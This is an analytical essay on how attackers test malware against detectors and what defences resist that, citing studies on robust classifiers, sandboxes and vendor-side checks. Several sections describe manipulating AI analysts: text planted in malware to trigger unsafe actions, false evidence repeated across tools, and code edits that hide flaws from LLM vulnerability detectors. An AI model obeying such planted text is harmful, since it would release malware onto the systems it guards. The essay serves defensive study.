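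Even a provider's own use of submitted code can upset users. In late October 2026, OpenAI began telling members of Daybreak Blue that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, partly to strengthen safeguards against misuse, even if they had opted out of sharing. Users reacted angrily, fearing that the company would train competing products on their work (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*). OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, said that users could continue to opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. These users had already accepted identity checks and monitoring. Sharing their code with antivirus makers would go much further, since OpenAI had not proposed to send it to anyone else.

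Defenders sometimes need secrecy for another reason. If an attacker built a program for a single victim and then sees it on a public scanner, the attacker learns that the victim has found it. The attacker may then destroy evidence or switch tools before the victim is ready to respond. That defender wants a private inspection, the same kind of service that Scan4You sold.

Providers could limit private inspection to verified organisations. A separate inspection service could keep those organisations' files private, while unverified users would get a clear notice before they upload that every file they submit will be shared with antivirus makers. An attacker would then have to either let the malware be shared or submit an identity for verification. Existing programmes do part of this. Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data by default so that it can look for misuse, and it plans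 to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. Neither measure passes files to antivirus makers.

For the arrangement to work, antivirus makers would have to act on shared files before the attacker released the malware. Delaying the verdict would give them more time to do so. If the service sent a file to antivirus makers at once but held back the verdict for a day, one of them might have written a detection by the time the attacker read a "benign" answer. Honest users without verification would also have to wait, which is reasonable for software they plan to install next month but not for a suspicious file on a computer they are using now.

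## Can inspecting code alone be made robust?

Delaying verdicts and sharing submitted files do nothing against an attacker with a private copy of the detector. Defenders would be safer with a detector that trial and error could not beat. This matters most for static inspection, because it uses the fewest resources to check a file and is the easiest method to test against in private.

Researchers have proposed several ways to harden static inspection, and most report good results against the attacks they tried. But Nasr and colleagues' work on language models showed that such results can be weak evidence of robustness when testers don't adapt their attacks to the defence.

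### Training on rewritten malware

A defender can train a detector on disguised malware so that it recognises similar disguises later. Tran and colleagues used a language model to produce the disguises for an Android classifier, which works from a map of which functions in a program call which others. Software picked out the functions that mattered most to the map or to the classifier's answer. A small open-weight model then rewrote each of those functions, or reorganised a group of them, with instructions not to change what the code did. The researchers added the results to the training data.

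They then measured how often the classifier named the right malware family for samples that a different model had rewritten.

| Extra training samples | Correct on rewrites of known samples | Correct on rewrites of new samples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 34% |
| Random functions removed | 63% | 39% |
| Random noise added to the data on every function | 72% | 43% |
| Groups of functions reorganised by a language model | 70% | 44% |

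Each column covers 100 samples, so one percentage point is one file. Random noise did about as well as the language model and used far fewer resources. The language model had a clearer lead on a separate set of unfamiliar malware, where it led to 64.4% correct, compared with 61.9% for noise and 57.7% for no extra training. All the methods helped most with malware the defender already had.

The attacking model rewrote each sample once and never saw the classifier's output, so the experiment did not test the classifier against an attacker who adapts. Tran and colleagues expected larger models to produce better training samples, but said commercial models were of limited use because they refused some prompts.

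*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) reports better results on Windows malware. After training on 1,033 altered files, its best detectors withstood about 95% of attacks and were no less accurate on ordinary files. However, the attacks came from a published toolkit, each ran for at most a minute, and the training had prepared the detectors for attacks of this kind.

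*More Is Never Less* includes a harder test, in which an attacker with a full copy of each Android detector altered every malicious app for three years. Each month, the detectors were retrained on 400 newly labelled apps, which could include altered ones. Retraining cut the evasion rate of the most accurate ordinary detector from about 96% to 25%. Several others still missed more than 80% of the altered malware they had originally caught.

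Retraining also didn't restore the best detector's accuracy. Its F1 score, which combines recall and precision into a score out of 100, was 48.1 without attacks and 36.7 with them. It fell to 30.3 when the attacker also tried to keep altered apps from being chosen for labelling. Even these results depend on analysts correctly labelling each month's apps, which is difficult if the detector has marked the malware benign and nothing else has flagged it.

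### Detectors that can only become more suspicious

Retraining addresses disguises that defenders have seen or can imagine. Many attacks add harmless-looking content to malware, because this is less likely to break the program than removing something. A monotonic detector makes this whole class of disguises useless, because it never lowers a file's maliciousness score when content is added.

Suppose a detector flags any file that scores 5 or more. It gives 4 points for code that reads saved passwords and 3 for code that sends files to a server. An ordinary detector also subtracts a point for each feature common in harmless software, while an add-only detector ignores those features.

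| File | Ordinary score | Add-only score |
|---|---|---|
| Malware that steals passwords | 7 | 7 |
| The same malware with three harmless features added | 4 | 7 |
| A legitimate password manager with the same features as the row above | 4 | 7 |

The attacker can get past the ordinary detector but not the add-only one. However, the add-only detector also flags the password manager, as the last row shows. To avoid that false alarm, its developers would have to raise the threshold, which would make the detector miss some malware.

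*Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to 1.1 million Windows programs from VirusTotal. Raising the value of any feature never lowers an add-only detector's output, so the researchers needed features that an attacker could raise but not easily lower. They dropped five of the 13 feature categories in an earlier detector, including the network addresses a program contacts, which attackers can easily change. Some of the remaining features came from running files in a sandbox, so the detector did not rely on static inspection alone.

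The researchers assumed an attacker who knew everything about the detector and could make any number of the changes they considered easy. They didn't need to simulate this attacker, because the mathematics guarantees that none of those changes can turn a malicious verdict into a benign one. The guarantee depends on their judgement of which changes are easy.

Averaged over five test dates, the add-only detector caught 61.9% of malware with a false-positive rate of 1.0%, while an ordinary detector caught 74.6% with a false-positive rate of 0.9%. Incer and colleagues called the difference of about 13 points the cost of security. The difference varies with the data. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), add-only detectors averaged 99% accuracy on a small collection of PDF files, with a false-positive rate under 2%.

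Defenders can avoid most of the loss in detection by running an ordinary detector alongside the add-only one and flagging a file if either one does. Incer and colleagues' combined detector caught 73% of malware at a false-positive rate of about 1%. The add-only part caught 56% by itself, and the combination would still catch that 56% against an attacker who could always evade the ordinary part.

The combination is worth using even if few attackers test their malware. If one malicious file in ten came from an attacker who had evaded the ordinary detector by adding content, the ordinary detector alone would catch 67% of all malware, the add-only detector 62% and the combination 71%. The combination catches more malware than the ordinary detector once about 2% of malware comes from such attackers. The add-only detector alone does so only once the share reaches about 16%.

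Microsoft uses the same arrangement. It added its first add-only models to its Defender antivirus product in late 2018, after reading the Berkeley research, and had three by July 2019. Microsoft reported that they caught less malware overall than ordinary models, but that one of them protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that Microsoft's other models missed. This is good evidence that the models are useful in practice, but Microsoft didn't publish their false-positive rate, and the count doesn't show whether attackers later learned to beat them.

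A digital signature lets a computer check which company released a program and that nobody has altered it since. Incer and colleagues counted the lack of a trusted company's signature as suspicious, since attackers can remove a signature but can't easily get one. They trusted only signers that had signed at least 100 harmless programs and no known malware, and checked the list by hand. Microsoft's models, by contrast, ignore signatures because criminals had obtained valid signing certificates by posing as real businesses. Ignoring signatures is safer, but it gives up a clue that would prevent some false alarms.

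### Reducing the cost, and the changes that still work

The detector in *More Is Never Less* is a recent attempt to make the add-only approach more accurate. Older detectors add up evidence from a fixed list of features chosen during training. This one uses a language-processing model to represent any feature's name as numbers, including names that weren't in its training data. It keeps only the strongest evidence of each kind, so many weak clues can't add up to a strong one.

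The researchers tested the detector on Android apps released over 30 months, using five kinds of attack that inserted up to 100 pieces of harmless code into each app. One attacker had a full copy of the detector and a method tailored to its design. None of the attacks succeeded. The detector's F1 score was 38.4, compared with 48.1 for a version without the add-only rule and 23.9 for an older add-only detector. Under attack, the unrestricted version did worse than the add-only one, scoring 36.7 or 30.3 even with monthly retraining.

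Reading more features helped because it made malware easier to distinguish from harmless apps. With the older fixed list of 10,000 features, 32% of malware overlapped completely with some harmless app, meaning the app had every listed feature the malware had, as in the password manager example. An add-only detector can't flag such malware without also flagging the harmless app. With every feature available, the share fell to 3%.

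The guarantee covers only additions, and *More Is Never Less* leaves open the case of an attacker who removes suspicious features without breaking the malware. Gimenez and colleagues point out that removing features usually requires the source code, which a criminal who rents malware may not have. But a group that writes its own malware has the source code, and language models are good at changing it. The guarantee would not have covered GTG-20006's agents, which changed whatever a security product had flagged.

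An add-only rule also fails if an attacker can lower some of the features it relies on. Gimenez and colleagues applied the rule to a standard set of Windows features, some of which are proportions that an attacker can lower by adding other content to the file. Add-only decision trees withstood the attacks on 73.5% of malware, slightly worse than the 75.0% for ordinary trees. When the researchers removed the features that the attacks had lowered, both versions withstood every attack but became less accurate. The chance that the detector ranks a random malicious file above a random harmless one fell from 97.5% to 93.8% for the ordinary trees and from 92.7% to 86.7% for the add-only ones.

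They also proved that every detector that resists a given set of changes is equivalent to an add-only detector with suitably chosen features. Defenders therefore can't avoid the add-only structure by designing a different kind of robust detector, but the proof doesn't provide a way to find the features. To resist an attacker who can rewrite source code, the features would have to reflect something the malware needs in order to work, and static inspection may not be able to detect it.

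Defenders can also limit how much any easily changed feature affects the score. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) describes detectors whose developers can prove that changing all such features will not turn a high-confidence malicious verdict into a benign one. The proof covers removing features as well as adding them, but only features that the developers have identified as easy to change.

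### What a certificate promises

A robustness certificate guarantees that no change up to a stated size will alter the detector's verdict on a particular file, whatever the attacker knows. Unlike a test result, it covers attacks within that limit that nobody has thought of yet.

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) produces robustness certificates with a detector that makes many copies of a file, deletes most of the bytes from each at random, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. In the version the paper recommends, each byte has a 99.5% chance of deletion, so a copy keeps about one byte in 200.

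Suppose an attacker changes r bytes. A copy that has lost all the changed bytes matches a copy of the original file, so it gets the same vote. The chance of this is p^r, where p is the chance of deleting each byte. This guarantees that if a share μ of the original file's copies got malicious votes, at least μ − 1 + p^r of the altered file's copies will too.

With p at 0.995 and 128 changed bytes, p^r is about 53%, so if the detector classified every copy of the original file as malicious, it will still do so for a majority of the altered file's copies. At 139 changed bytes, the guaranteed share falls below half and the certificate no longer holds, whatever the file's size. The detector can only estimate μ from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty.

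On one test set, the detector classified 91% of files correctly with a certificate of at least 128 bytes. Its median certificate was 137 bytes, and its accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% for an undefended detector. Deleting 99.9% of bytes raised the median certificate to 688 bytes but cut accuracy to 83.7%. On a second set, from VirusTotal, accuracy fell to 86.9% and the median certificate was only 68 bytes. Adjusting the voting threshold helped more, raising the median certificate for malicious files in the first set to 582 bytes without reducing accuracy.

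A guarantee of 128 bytes has some practical value. Huang and colleagues ran a set of signature-style rules on malware and found that 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so an attacker could defeat most of them with an edit small enough for the certificate to cover.

Rewriting malware changes far more of a file than these certificates cover. The median certificate covered about 0.06% of a file, which implies a typical file of around 250,000 bytes. Changing 1% of that file would alter 2,500 bytes, 18 times the certified amount. A crypting service encrypts the entire malicious program, and a language model may rewrite dozens of functions.

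Gimenez and colleagues consider the size of a change the wrong measure for malware. Attackers keep changes to a photograph small because it has to look normal to a person. Nobody looks at the bytes of a program, so the attacker only needs the program to work. Four of the six published attacks that Huang and colleagues tried produced files well outside the certified range. The detector still resisted four of the six better than the undefended one did, and cut the success of one by 20 percentage points. This result is more convincing than a test with unmodified tools because the researchers had adapted some of the attacks to their defence.

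*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) certifies robustness to changes in a file's features instead of its bytes. Its detector makes 50 copies of a file's list of 2,381 features, removes groups of features and adds noise to others, then classifies the file by a vote over the copies. This kind of certificate is hard to use because a distance between two lists of features doesn't translate into a number of changes to a program.

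The tests are also weak evidence of how well the defence would work against attackers. Giri and colleagues altered malware with an automatic rewriting tool, but their undefended detector caught 99.80% of it, compared with 99.86% for the defended one. The defence made a large difference only when they added random noise to the features. With noise in 40% of the feature groups, the undefended detector caught 84.1% and the defended one 99.6%. Random noise is more like damage to a file than like the changes an attacker would choose for their effect on the verdict.

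### Separating a sample's text from the analyst's instructions

LLM analysts need a further protection because malware can contain text aimed at them. The obvious first step is a filter that finds and removes such text, but *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) notes that researchers have already got past two such filters, one that matched patterns and one that used a neural network. A filter has to recognise every wording an attacker might choose, and the attacker can test wordings in private.

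Defenders can instead limit what text inside a program can do. Santos-Grueiro tested this with two models on 20 purpose-built programs, some of which contained text meant to trigger an unsafe action. Without protection, the models proposed the action in 35 of 40 cases. When the software presented the program's text only as data and kept the human analyst's instructions separate, they still proposed it in 15 cases. A check outside the model then blocked all 15 and allowed all 40 legitimate requests in matching cases.

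The outside check worked because it compared each proposed action with what the human analyst had authorised, without depending on the model's judgement. Nothing written in the malware could change that authorisation. A defender can apply the same principle to verdicts by not letting the model release a file from quarantine on its own.

Santos-Grueiro also looked at false evidence. One line of text in a program may appear in the output of several analysis tools, and a model can mistake this for several independent findings. A rule that counted each appearance separately accepted 23 of 40 false claims about what a program did. A rule that traced each finding to its origin and counted each origin once accepted none of the false claims but accepted all 40 true ones. In a second experiment with three real analysis tools, the first rule accepted all 32 false claims and the second rejected them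 all.

These programs were synthetic, and the planted text did not change in response to the defences. An attacker who knew the rule could plant several unrelated pieces of false evidence. The stronger safeguard is that the rule confirmed a claim only if there was also evidence from the program's structure or behaviour, which is harder to fake than text.

Claims about identity need similar treatment, since Choi, Jung and colleagues found that misleading context fooled a model that ignored direct commands. If a file is labeled as a well-known company's installer, software can check whether that company signed it. A missing signature should make the file more suspicious, but a valid one shouldn't clear it, because criminals sometimes obtain certificates by fraud. Used this way, the check follows the add-only rule, so no claim in the file can lower its score.

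When a model refuses to analyze a file, a person should review it. Santos-Grueiro's scoring likewise never counted an unresolved answer as safe. But attackers can create work for reviewers with files designed to provoke refusals. If each review takes ten minutes, 100 such files would take about 17 hours. Running detectors that need less compute first would remove many of these files from the queue.

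### Defences for the model's own judgement

Even if a model never follows instructions in a file, changes to the code itself can affect its verdict. The best evidence on defences comes from a related task, finding security flaws in source code. The attacker there wants flawed code to pass inspection, much like getting malware past a detector, but the code doesn't have to do anything malicious. Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, found that for five of six models, at least one of five kinds of harmless-looking change could hide 87% or more of the flaws the model had caught.

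They then tried three defences. One was to remove comments and other inactive text before the model read the code, which completely stopped three of the five kinds of change and had no effect on the other two. It also changed the models' verdicts on code that nobody had tampered with. One model caught 1,685 flaws instead of 1,552, which suggests that comments had been influencing its judgement.

Randomly changing names in the code helped little. The researchers made five copies of each piece of code, changed some names at random in each, and took a majority vote of the model's answers. For the one kind of attack they tested, the evasion rate fell from 43.5% to 34.6% for one model, from 85.4% to 82.7% for another and from 16.3% to 14.6% for the third. The attacker had chosen changes that still worked after small random edits, so the models gave the same wrong answer for most of the copies.

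The third defence was adversarial training. Sun and colleagues trained one model on examples of all five attacks, then prepared new attacks against the resulting model, as a real attacker would. The success rate of one kind of change fell from 99% to zero, but another's rose from 43% to 90%. The share of detected flaws that the model still caught under all five attacks rose from 0.13% to 3.88%, or from 2 flaws to about 48. The model also caught fewer flaws in unaltered code, 24.7% instead of 31.0%.

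The trained model was small and caught few flaws to begin with, so a stronger one might gain more. GPT-5-mini did best without any defence, with 56% of its detections surviving all five attacks. But the researchers had prepared those attacks on a different model. GPT-5-mini also flagged 54% of harmless code, so part of its apparent robustness may come from flagging so much code.

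## Does watching behaviour or hiding the detector break the loop?

Static inspection is easy to beat because malware can look different and still do the same thing. Behavioural detection examines what a program does, which an attacker has less freedom to change. A program that steals passwords has to read them and send them somewhere, however its author rewrites the code. But harmless programs also read files and send data, so the attacker can still try to make theft look like ordinary activity.

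Defenders can also make testing less useful by denying attackers an accurate copy of the detector. Vendors can keep part of it on their own servers, vary it, limit repeated submissions or check who buys it.

### Following the stolen data

Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloak and Detonate*, compared static and behavioural detection of malicious skills for coding agents. They collected 1,613 malicious skills from a public marketplace's archive and disguised them without removing the harmful behaviour. The more effective of their two disguise methods got over 90% of the skills past each of eight scanners. All the scanners were open source, so the attacker in this study could read their rules.

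The labels on those 1,613 skills were unreliable, so the researchers measured detection rates on other collections, including one of 622 real malicious skills whose harm they could reproduce in a sandbox.

| Detector | Unchanged skills caught | First disguise | Second disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best static scanner | 99% | 10% | 10% |
| Language model asked whether the skill is malicious | 84% | 79% | 57% |
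| Sandbox that tracks sensitive data | 88% | 84% | 91% |

The researchers had tuned the first disguise against that static scanner, as an attacker in a testing loop would. On unchanged skills, the scanner did better than the sandbox, so it is still useful against attackers who don't test.

The sandbox runs each skill with a real coding agent. When the skill tries to read a sensitive file, such as a stored login key, the sandbox supplies a unique marker in place of the contents. It follows the marker through files, programs and the agent's text. A program that has read marked data passes the mark to every file it writes afterwards, so encrypting the data doesn't remove the mark. If marked data goes to an internet address that is not on an approved list, the system classifies the skill as malicious. It also flags skills that write outside approved folders or install programs from untrusted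 sources.

Tracking the data mainly prevents false alarms. In a separate benchmark built from 150 malicious skills and their disguised versions, the sandbox caught 97% with a false-positive rate of 2%. Without the tracking, it caught 96%, but the false-positive rate rose to 16%, because many harmless skills also open sensitive files or use the network.

The 2% comes from three false alarms among 150 harmless samples, apparently 50 skills in three versions each. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 6%.

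Most of the real malicious skills that the sandbox missed contained an instruction that the agent read but didn't carry out, so there was no harmful behaviour to observe. Others needed a server or account that the sandbox didn't provide, and a few ran past the 15-minute time limit.

Ji and colleagues disguised the skills to evade scanners, not their own sandbox. Lan and Xiao (2026) also targeted scanners in *Runtime Skill Audit*. They rewrote 20 malicious skills over several rounds, keeping the versions that static scanners rated least suspicious. One scanner went from catching all 20 to catching none after one round, and another did so after two. A system that ran the skills still caught 19 or 20 in every round, but Lan and Xiao never used its verdicts to guide the rewriting.

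An attacker who adapts to a behavioural detector can evade it. The detector in *Whetstones* (Luo, 2026) caught an adapting test program 93% of the time, with a false-positive rate of 3.84%, but missed a later variant.

### What it costs to run everything

Ji and colleagues' sandbox took about 153 seconds per skill, compared with 21 for the static scanner. They considered this acceptable for a check that happens once, before installation. One machine running the sandbox would need about 174 days to check the 98,380 skills that *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) examined, compared with 24 days for the static scanner.

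That study confirmed 157 malicious skills, or 0.16% of the collection. If the sandbox caught 87% of them and wrongly flagged 2% of the other skills, it would raise about 137 real alarms and 1,960 false ones, so about one alarm in 15 would be real.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* reduced the work by running only 4,287 skills that had already looked suspicious. Two people reviewed each of the 762 that did something suspicious when run. Most of the 605 they didn't confirm as malicious were harmless tools with security-related functions, such as password managers.

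Running only suspicious files saves time but brings back the weakness of static inspection. If the static scanner flags 10% of disguised malware and only flagged files go to the sandbox, a sandbox that catches 87% of what it runs will catch about 9% of all the disguised malware. Ji and colleagues recommend static scanning as a quick first filter, but not as a reason to trust a skill. A marketplace can follow that advice by running every new skill once and using the static result only to decide which to run first.

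### Delay, and harm before the verdict

People won't wait two and a half minutes whenever they open a file, so endpoint products usually let a program start and watch it on the user's computer. Behavioural detection can then begin only once the malware is running.

AVLab's *Recent Results in September 2025* (2025) covers tests of 15 products on 401 malware samples. On average, the products stopped a quarter of the samples only after launch and took 24 seconds to deal with a threat. AVLab recorded no potential data breaches, so the products were apparently fast enough for these samples. But a computer uploading 100 megabits a second could send out 300 megabytes in 24 seconds, and a small file of saved passwords in a fraction of a second.

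A product can undo some harm, for example by deleting files that the malware created, but it can't retrieve stolen data. Behavioural detection is therefore more useful against malware that has to work for hours or days than against a quick theft.

### Real computers are harder than sandboxes

Researchers often report that behavioural detectors catch over 90% of malware. In *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether this holds outside the sandbox, using about a million recordings of 26,000 programs running on real computers. The malicious programs had got past an antivirus company's defences and infected users' machines.

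At a false-positive rate of 1%, detectors that had caught about 95% of malware in sandboxes caught about 17% on real computers. Training them on recordings from real computers raised this to 49%, and further improvements raised it to 52%.

Part of the drop occurs because products run signatures and other static checks first, which handle the easy files and leave the difficult ones to behavioural detectors on real computers. When Kaya and colleagues adjusted the sandbox tests for this, detection fell from 95% to about 60%. Programs also behaved differently from one computer to another, while related samples behaved almost identically in a sandbox. A detector could therefore learn the peculiarities of the sandbox and treat them as signs of malware.

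The 49% is the share of malware caught by behavioural detection after static inspection has missed it. Suppose static inspection catches 900 of 1,000 malicious programs and behavioural detection catches 49 of the other 100, for a total of 949. If attackers' testing got all 1,000 past static inspection and behavioural detection still caught 49%, the total would fall to 490. Behavioural detection would limit the damage from testing, but customers would be much less safe than the product's usual results suggest.

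### Malware that behaves differently under observation

Some malware looks for signs of a sandbox and stays inactive if it finds them. Kaya and colleagues cite an estimate that 40% to 80% of malware tries to evade sandboxes. Because this evasion often made malware stop early in a sandbox, their detectors learned to treat very short recordings as malicious, which was useless on real computers.

*A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (2026) describes how defenders responded by hiding the signs of simulated computers, then running samples on real hardware and comparing each program's behaviour in different environments. This comparison exposes programs that are harmless in one environment and active in another.

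Ji and colleagues expect the same contest over agent skills and conclude that no sandbox is guaranteed to reveal everything a skill might do. *The Devil Wears Markdown* likewise warns that seeing no malicious action doesn't prove a skill harmless. Running skills still helped in its tests, where adding sandbox evidence to a language model's reading of the files raised the F1 score from 0.70 to 0.85.

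Watching programs on users' computers avoids part of this problem, because malware that stays inactive there achieves nothing. But the attacker can install the same endpoint product on a test computer and see whether it reacts to the malware. The other designs are meant to deny attackers that accurate test.

### Detectors on the vendor's servers

A vendor can put part of the detector in the product and keep the rest on its own servers. An attacker who buys the product then can't take the whole detector apart, and has to query those servers to find out what the rest would decide.

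Microsoft's *Turn on block at first sight* describes one such system. When Defender finds a suspicious file it doesn't recognise, it locks the file and uploads a copy. Microsoft's servers analyse the copy and either let the file run or block it in all future encounters. Microsoft explains that without the servers, Defender is limited to the analysis it can do on the computer itself.

An independent test gives an idea of how much the servers add. For its *Malware Protection Test* (2026), AV-Comparatives scanned each sample with each product offline and online, then ran, with internet access, any that the product had missed. A post in the forum thread *AV-Comparatives Consumer Malware Protection Test March 2026* reports that one product, Panda, detected 56.1% of samples offline and 88.2% online, and stopped 99.17% in the end. With a connection, Panda therefore stopped about 98% of the samples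 it had missed offline. An attacker who tested offline would have wrongly expected those samples to get through.

This gap is unusually large, and it comes from a forum post about a single product. The servers may also have recognised some samples because other customers had already encountered them, which wouldn't help against a newly built file.

An attacker can still buy the product and test malware against it online, which gives accurate verdicts but may send the file to the vendor. Testing offline keeps the file private but gives less reliable verdicts.

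Nothing that ships with the product can stay secret for long. VPNCentral's *Researchers decrypt Palo Alto Cortex XDR BIOC rules* reports that researchers decrypted the behavioural rules inside a commercial endpoint product, and that the vendor fixed the resulting weakness largely by removing broad exceptions.

Checking files on a security company's servers causes honest users small delays and some loss of privacy. Microsoft holds a suspicious file for 10 seconds by default while its servers check it, and administrators can extend this. Some customers can't allow uploads because their files are confidential, and computers without a connection get weaker protection.

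### Detectors that vary

Cohen suggested in the 1980s that defenders should not all run the same detector. A vendor can apply this within one product by giving customers different models or replacing the models often. An attacker who evades their own copy can then be less sure of evading the victim's.

Giving customers different versions of a detector makes testing malware against one version less useful to an attacker, especially if the versions differ a lot. Suppose a vendor distributes ten versions at random, and malware that beats one has a 40% chance of beating each of the others. Malware that beat the version it was tested against would get past 46% of customers' detectors on average. If the versions were more alike and the chance was 90%, it would get past 91%. The vendor would also get a sample of the malware from customers whose versions caught it.

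*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2023) tested detectors that change over time. Attacks were less successful against detectors that used more varied models and changed their behaviour as they ran, but the performance of these detectors was still, in the paper's words, "far from perfect". An attacker with partial knowledge who could submit queries often evaded even the better ones. According to the paper, leaked settings could also compromise a defence, and a detector whose changes depend on what users submit is an easy target.

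An attacker can respond by buying several copies, but it is harder to build malware that beats ten different models than malware that beats one. Changing the model over time protects better against leaks, because nobody can buy a model that the vendor hasn't trained yet. The attacker gets each update when other customers do, but has to test the malware again every time.

The vendor has to check every version for false alarms. Customers may also find that one office's computers block a harmless program that runs normally at another, which makes the mistake harder to report and fix.

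### Limits on near-identical submissions

A testing loop produces many slightly different versions of one file. Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) that a hosted detector keep a history of submissions and look for such sequences. They also devised attacks that could evade their defence.

Later systems work in much the same way. As *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) explains, they compare each submission with the stored ones and, if it is too similar to any of them, reject it or ban the account.

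*MalProtect* (2023) applied the idea to malware. An attacker who queried repeatedly and made random changes evaded unprotected detectors over 70% of the time on average, and earlier defences of this kind over 60% of the time in most cases. Against MalProtect, the evasion rate peaked at about 18%. An attacker who knew how MalProtect judged similarity might do better. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) concluded that such defences in general are not yet secure.

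*Blacklight* (2020) raised a more basic problem with Chen and colleagues' defence. The defence detected only a small proportion of an attacker's queries, so a persistent attacker with several accounts could continue the attack.

Software developers also submit near-identical files, since each new build of a program differs slightly from the last. A company that scans 50 builds a day would look much like an attacker. Vendors can reduce the harm to legitimate developers by delaying verdicts or asking for an explanation before banning anyone. Crypting makes builds of the same malware look very different, so a vendor would probably have to compare what the files do when they run. That takes more computing and requires storing more data about customers' files.

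### Checking who buys the product

Vetting customers can stop some testing before it starts. SentinelOne recommends automatically scoring licence requests for signs of risk, such as a mismatch between the applicant's web domain and the company they claim to represent. A person can then review the riskiest requests, or the system can block them before the applicant receives anything.

Vetting fails if even one seller approves an attacker. If each seller independently spotted 80% of false applications, an attacker who applied to ten would have an 89% chance of getting a licence. Attackers can also skip the application by using a real customer's stolen login.

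Strict vetting is hardest on new businesses, because a real company that registered its website last month and has no public record may look much like a fake one. Longer checks also make it harder to offer free trials, which small companies may rely on to compare products.

### When the test reaches the vendor

Attackers who test online can reveal more than the file they are testing. While investigating an extortion attempt, Unit 42 found two unfamiliar computers connected to the client's network. The attackers had installed older versions of Palo Alto Networks' endpoint product on them to test a tool for getting past it. The connection let investigators see the attackers' files, including the tool, and identify a person they believed, with moderate confidence, was behind its sale. The attempt to get past the product had failed.

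In September 2025, Huntress described a similar stroke of luck. Someone researching another security product clicked on a Huntress advertisement and started a free trial. Malware alerts drew the analysts' attention, and they recognised the computer's name from earlier attacks. They removed the software 84 minutes after it was installed. The information they gathered helped them find 20 more compromised accounts. It isn't clear whether this person was testing malware or just wanted protection.

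The network security company Sophos (2024) placed monitoring software on devices that attackers were using to research ways to break into its products. This allowed it to pre-empt several attacks and obtain some of the attackers' tools before they were widely used. Sophos' *Pacific Rim Timeline 2018-2024* also records that a search of old data found a device in Chengdu, China, apparently used to test the exploits from one mass attack. Vendors that keep records can therefore learn from a test even if they didn't recognise it at the time.

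Such monitoring raises the same privacy question as monitoring by an AI provider. Techzine reports that some security specialists were concerned about how closely these products can watch anyone, malicious or not. Others replied that the person being monitored had installed the software voluntarily and turned out to be an attacker. Huntress pointed out that any such product has to monitor the computer to detect threats.

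A vendor that recognises a test also has to decide what to show the attacker. If it blocks the file, the attacker learns that the file needs changing. If it returns a false "benign" verdict while preparing a detection, the attacker might release malware that the vendor can already stop. But if the vendor has mistaken a victim's computer for a test machine, that verdict would let the malware run.

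### What survives publication

A design that works only while it stays secret gives little lasting protection, because attackers can buy, steal or analyse products. The table compares the protection each design would still give if attackers knew exactly how it works.

| Design | What the attacker must have or know | What still works if the design is public | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
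| Behavioural detection | The product, and a test computer similar to the victim's | The malware still has to carry out the theft or damage | Harm before the verdict, and false alarms on tools that handle sensitive data |
| Detector on the vendor's servers | Online verdicts | Accurate tests can still give the vendor a copy of the file | Short waits, uploaded files and weaker protection offline |
| Models that vary | The version the victim is running | The attacker still can't test against a future model | Inconsistent false alarms |
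| Limits on near-identical submissions | How the vendor measures similarity | A long series of tests still needs more accounts | Interruptions for developers, and a stored history of files |
| Customer vetting | A convincing false company or a stolen login | The vendor can still revoke access | Delays and refusals, especially for new companies |

The last four designs are much stronger together. Suppose an attacker needs 1,000 attempts and the vendor allows 20 near-identical files per account. The attacker then needs 50 accounts, which are easy to get if anyone can start a free trial with an email address but hard to get if each one requires a convincing fake company. But the limit counts only files that reach the vendor, so an attacker can still test as often as they like against any part of the detector that runs on the customer's computer.
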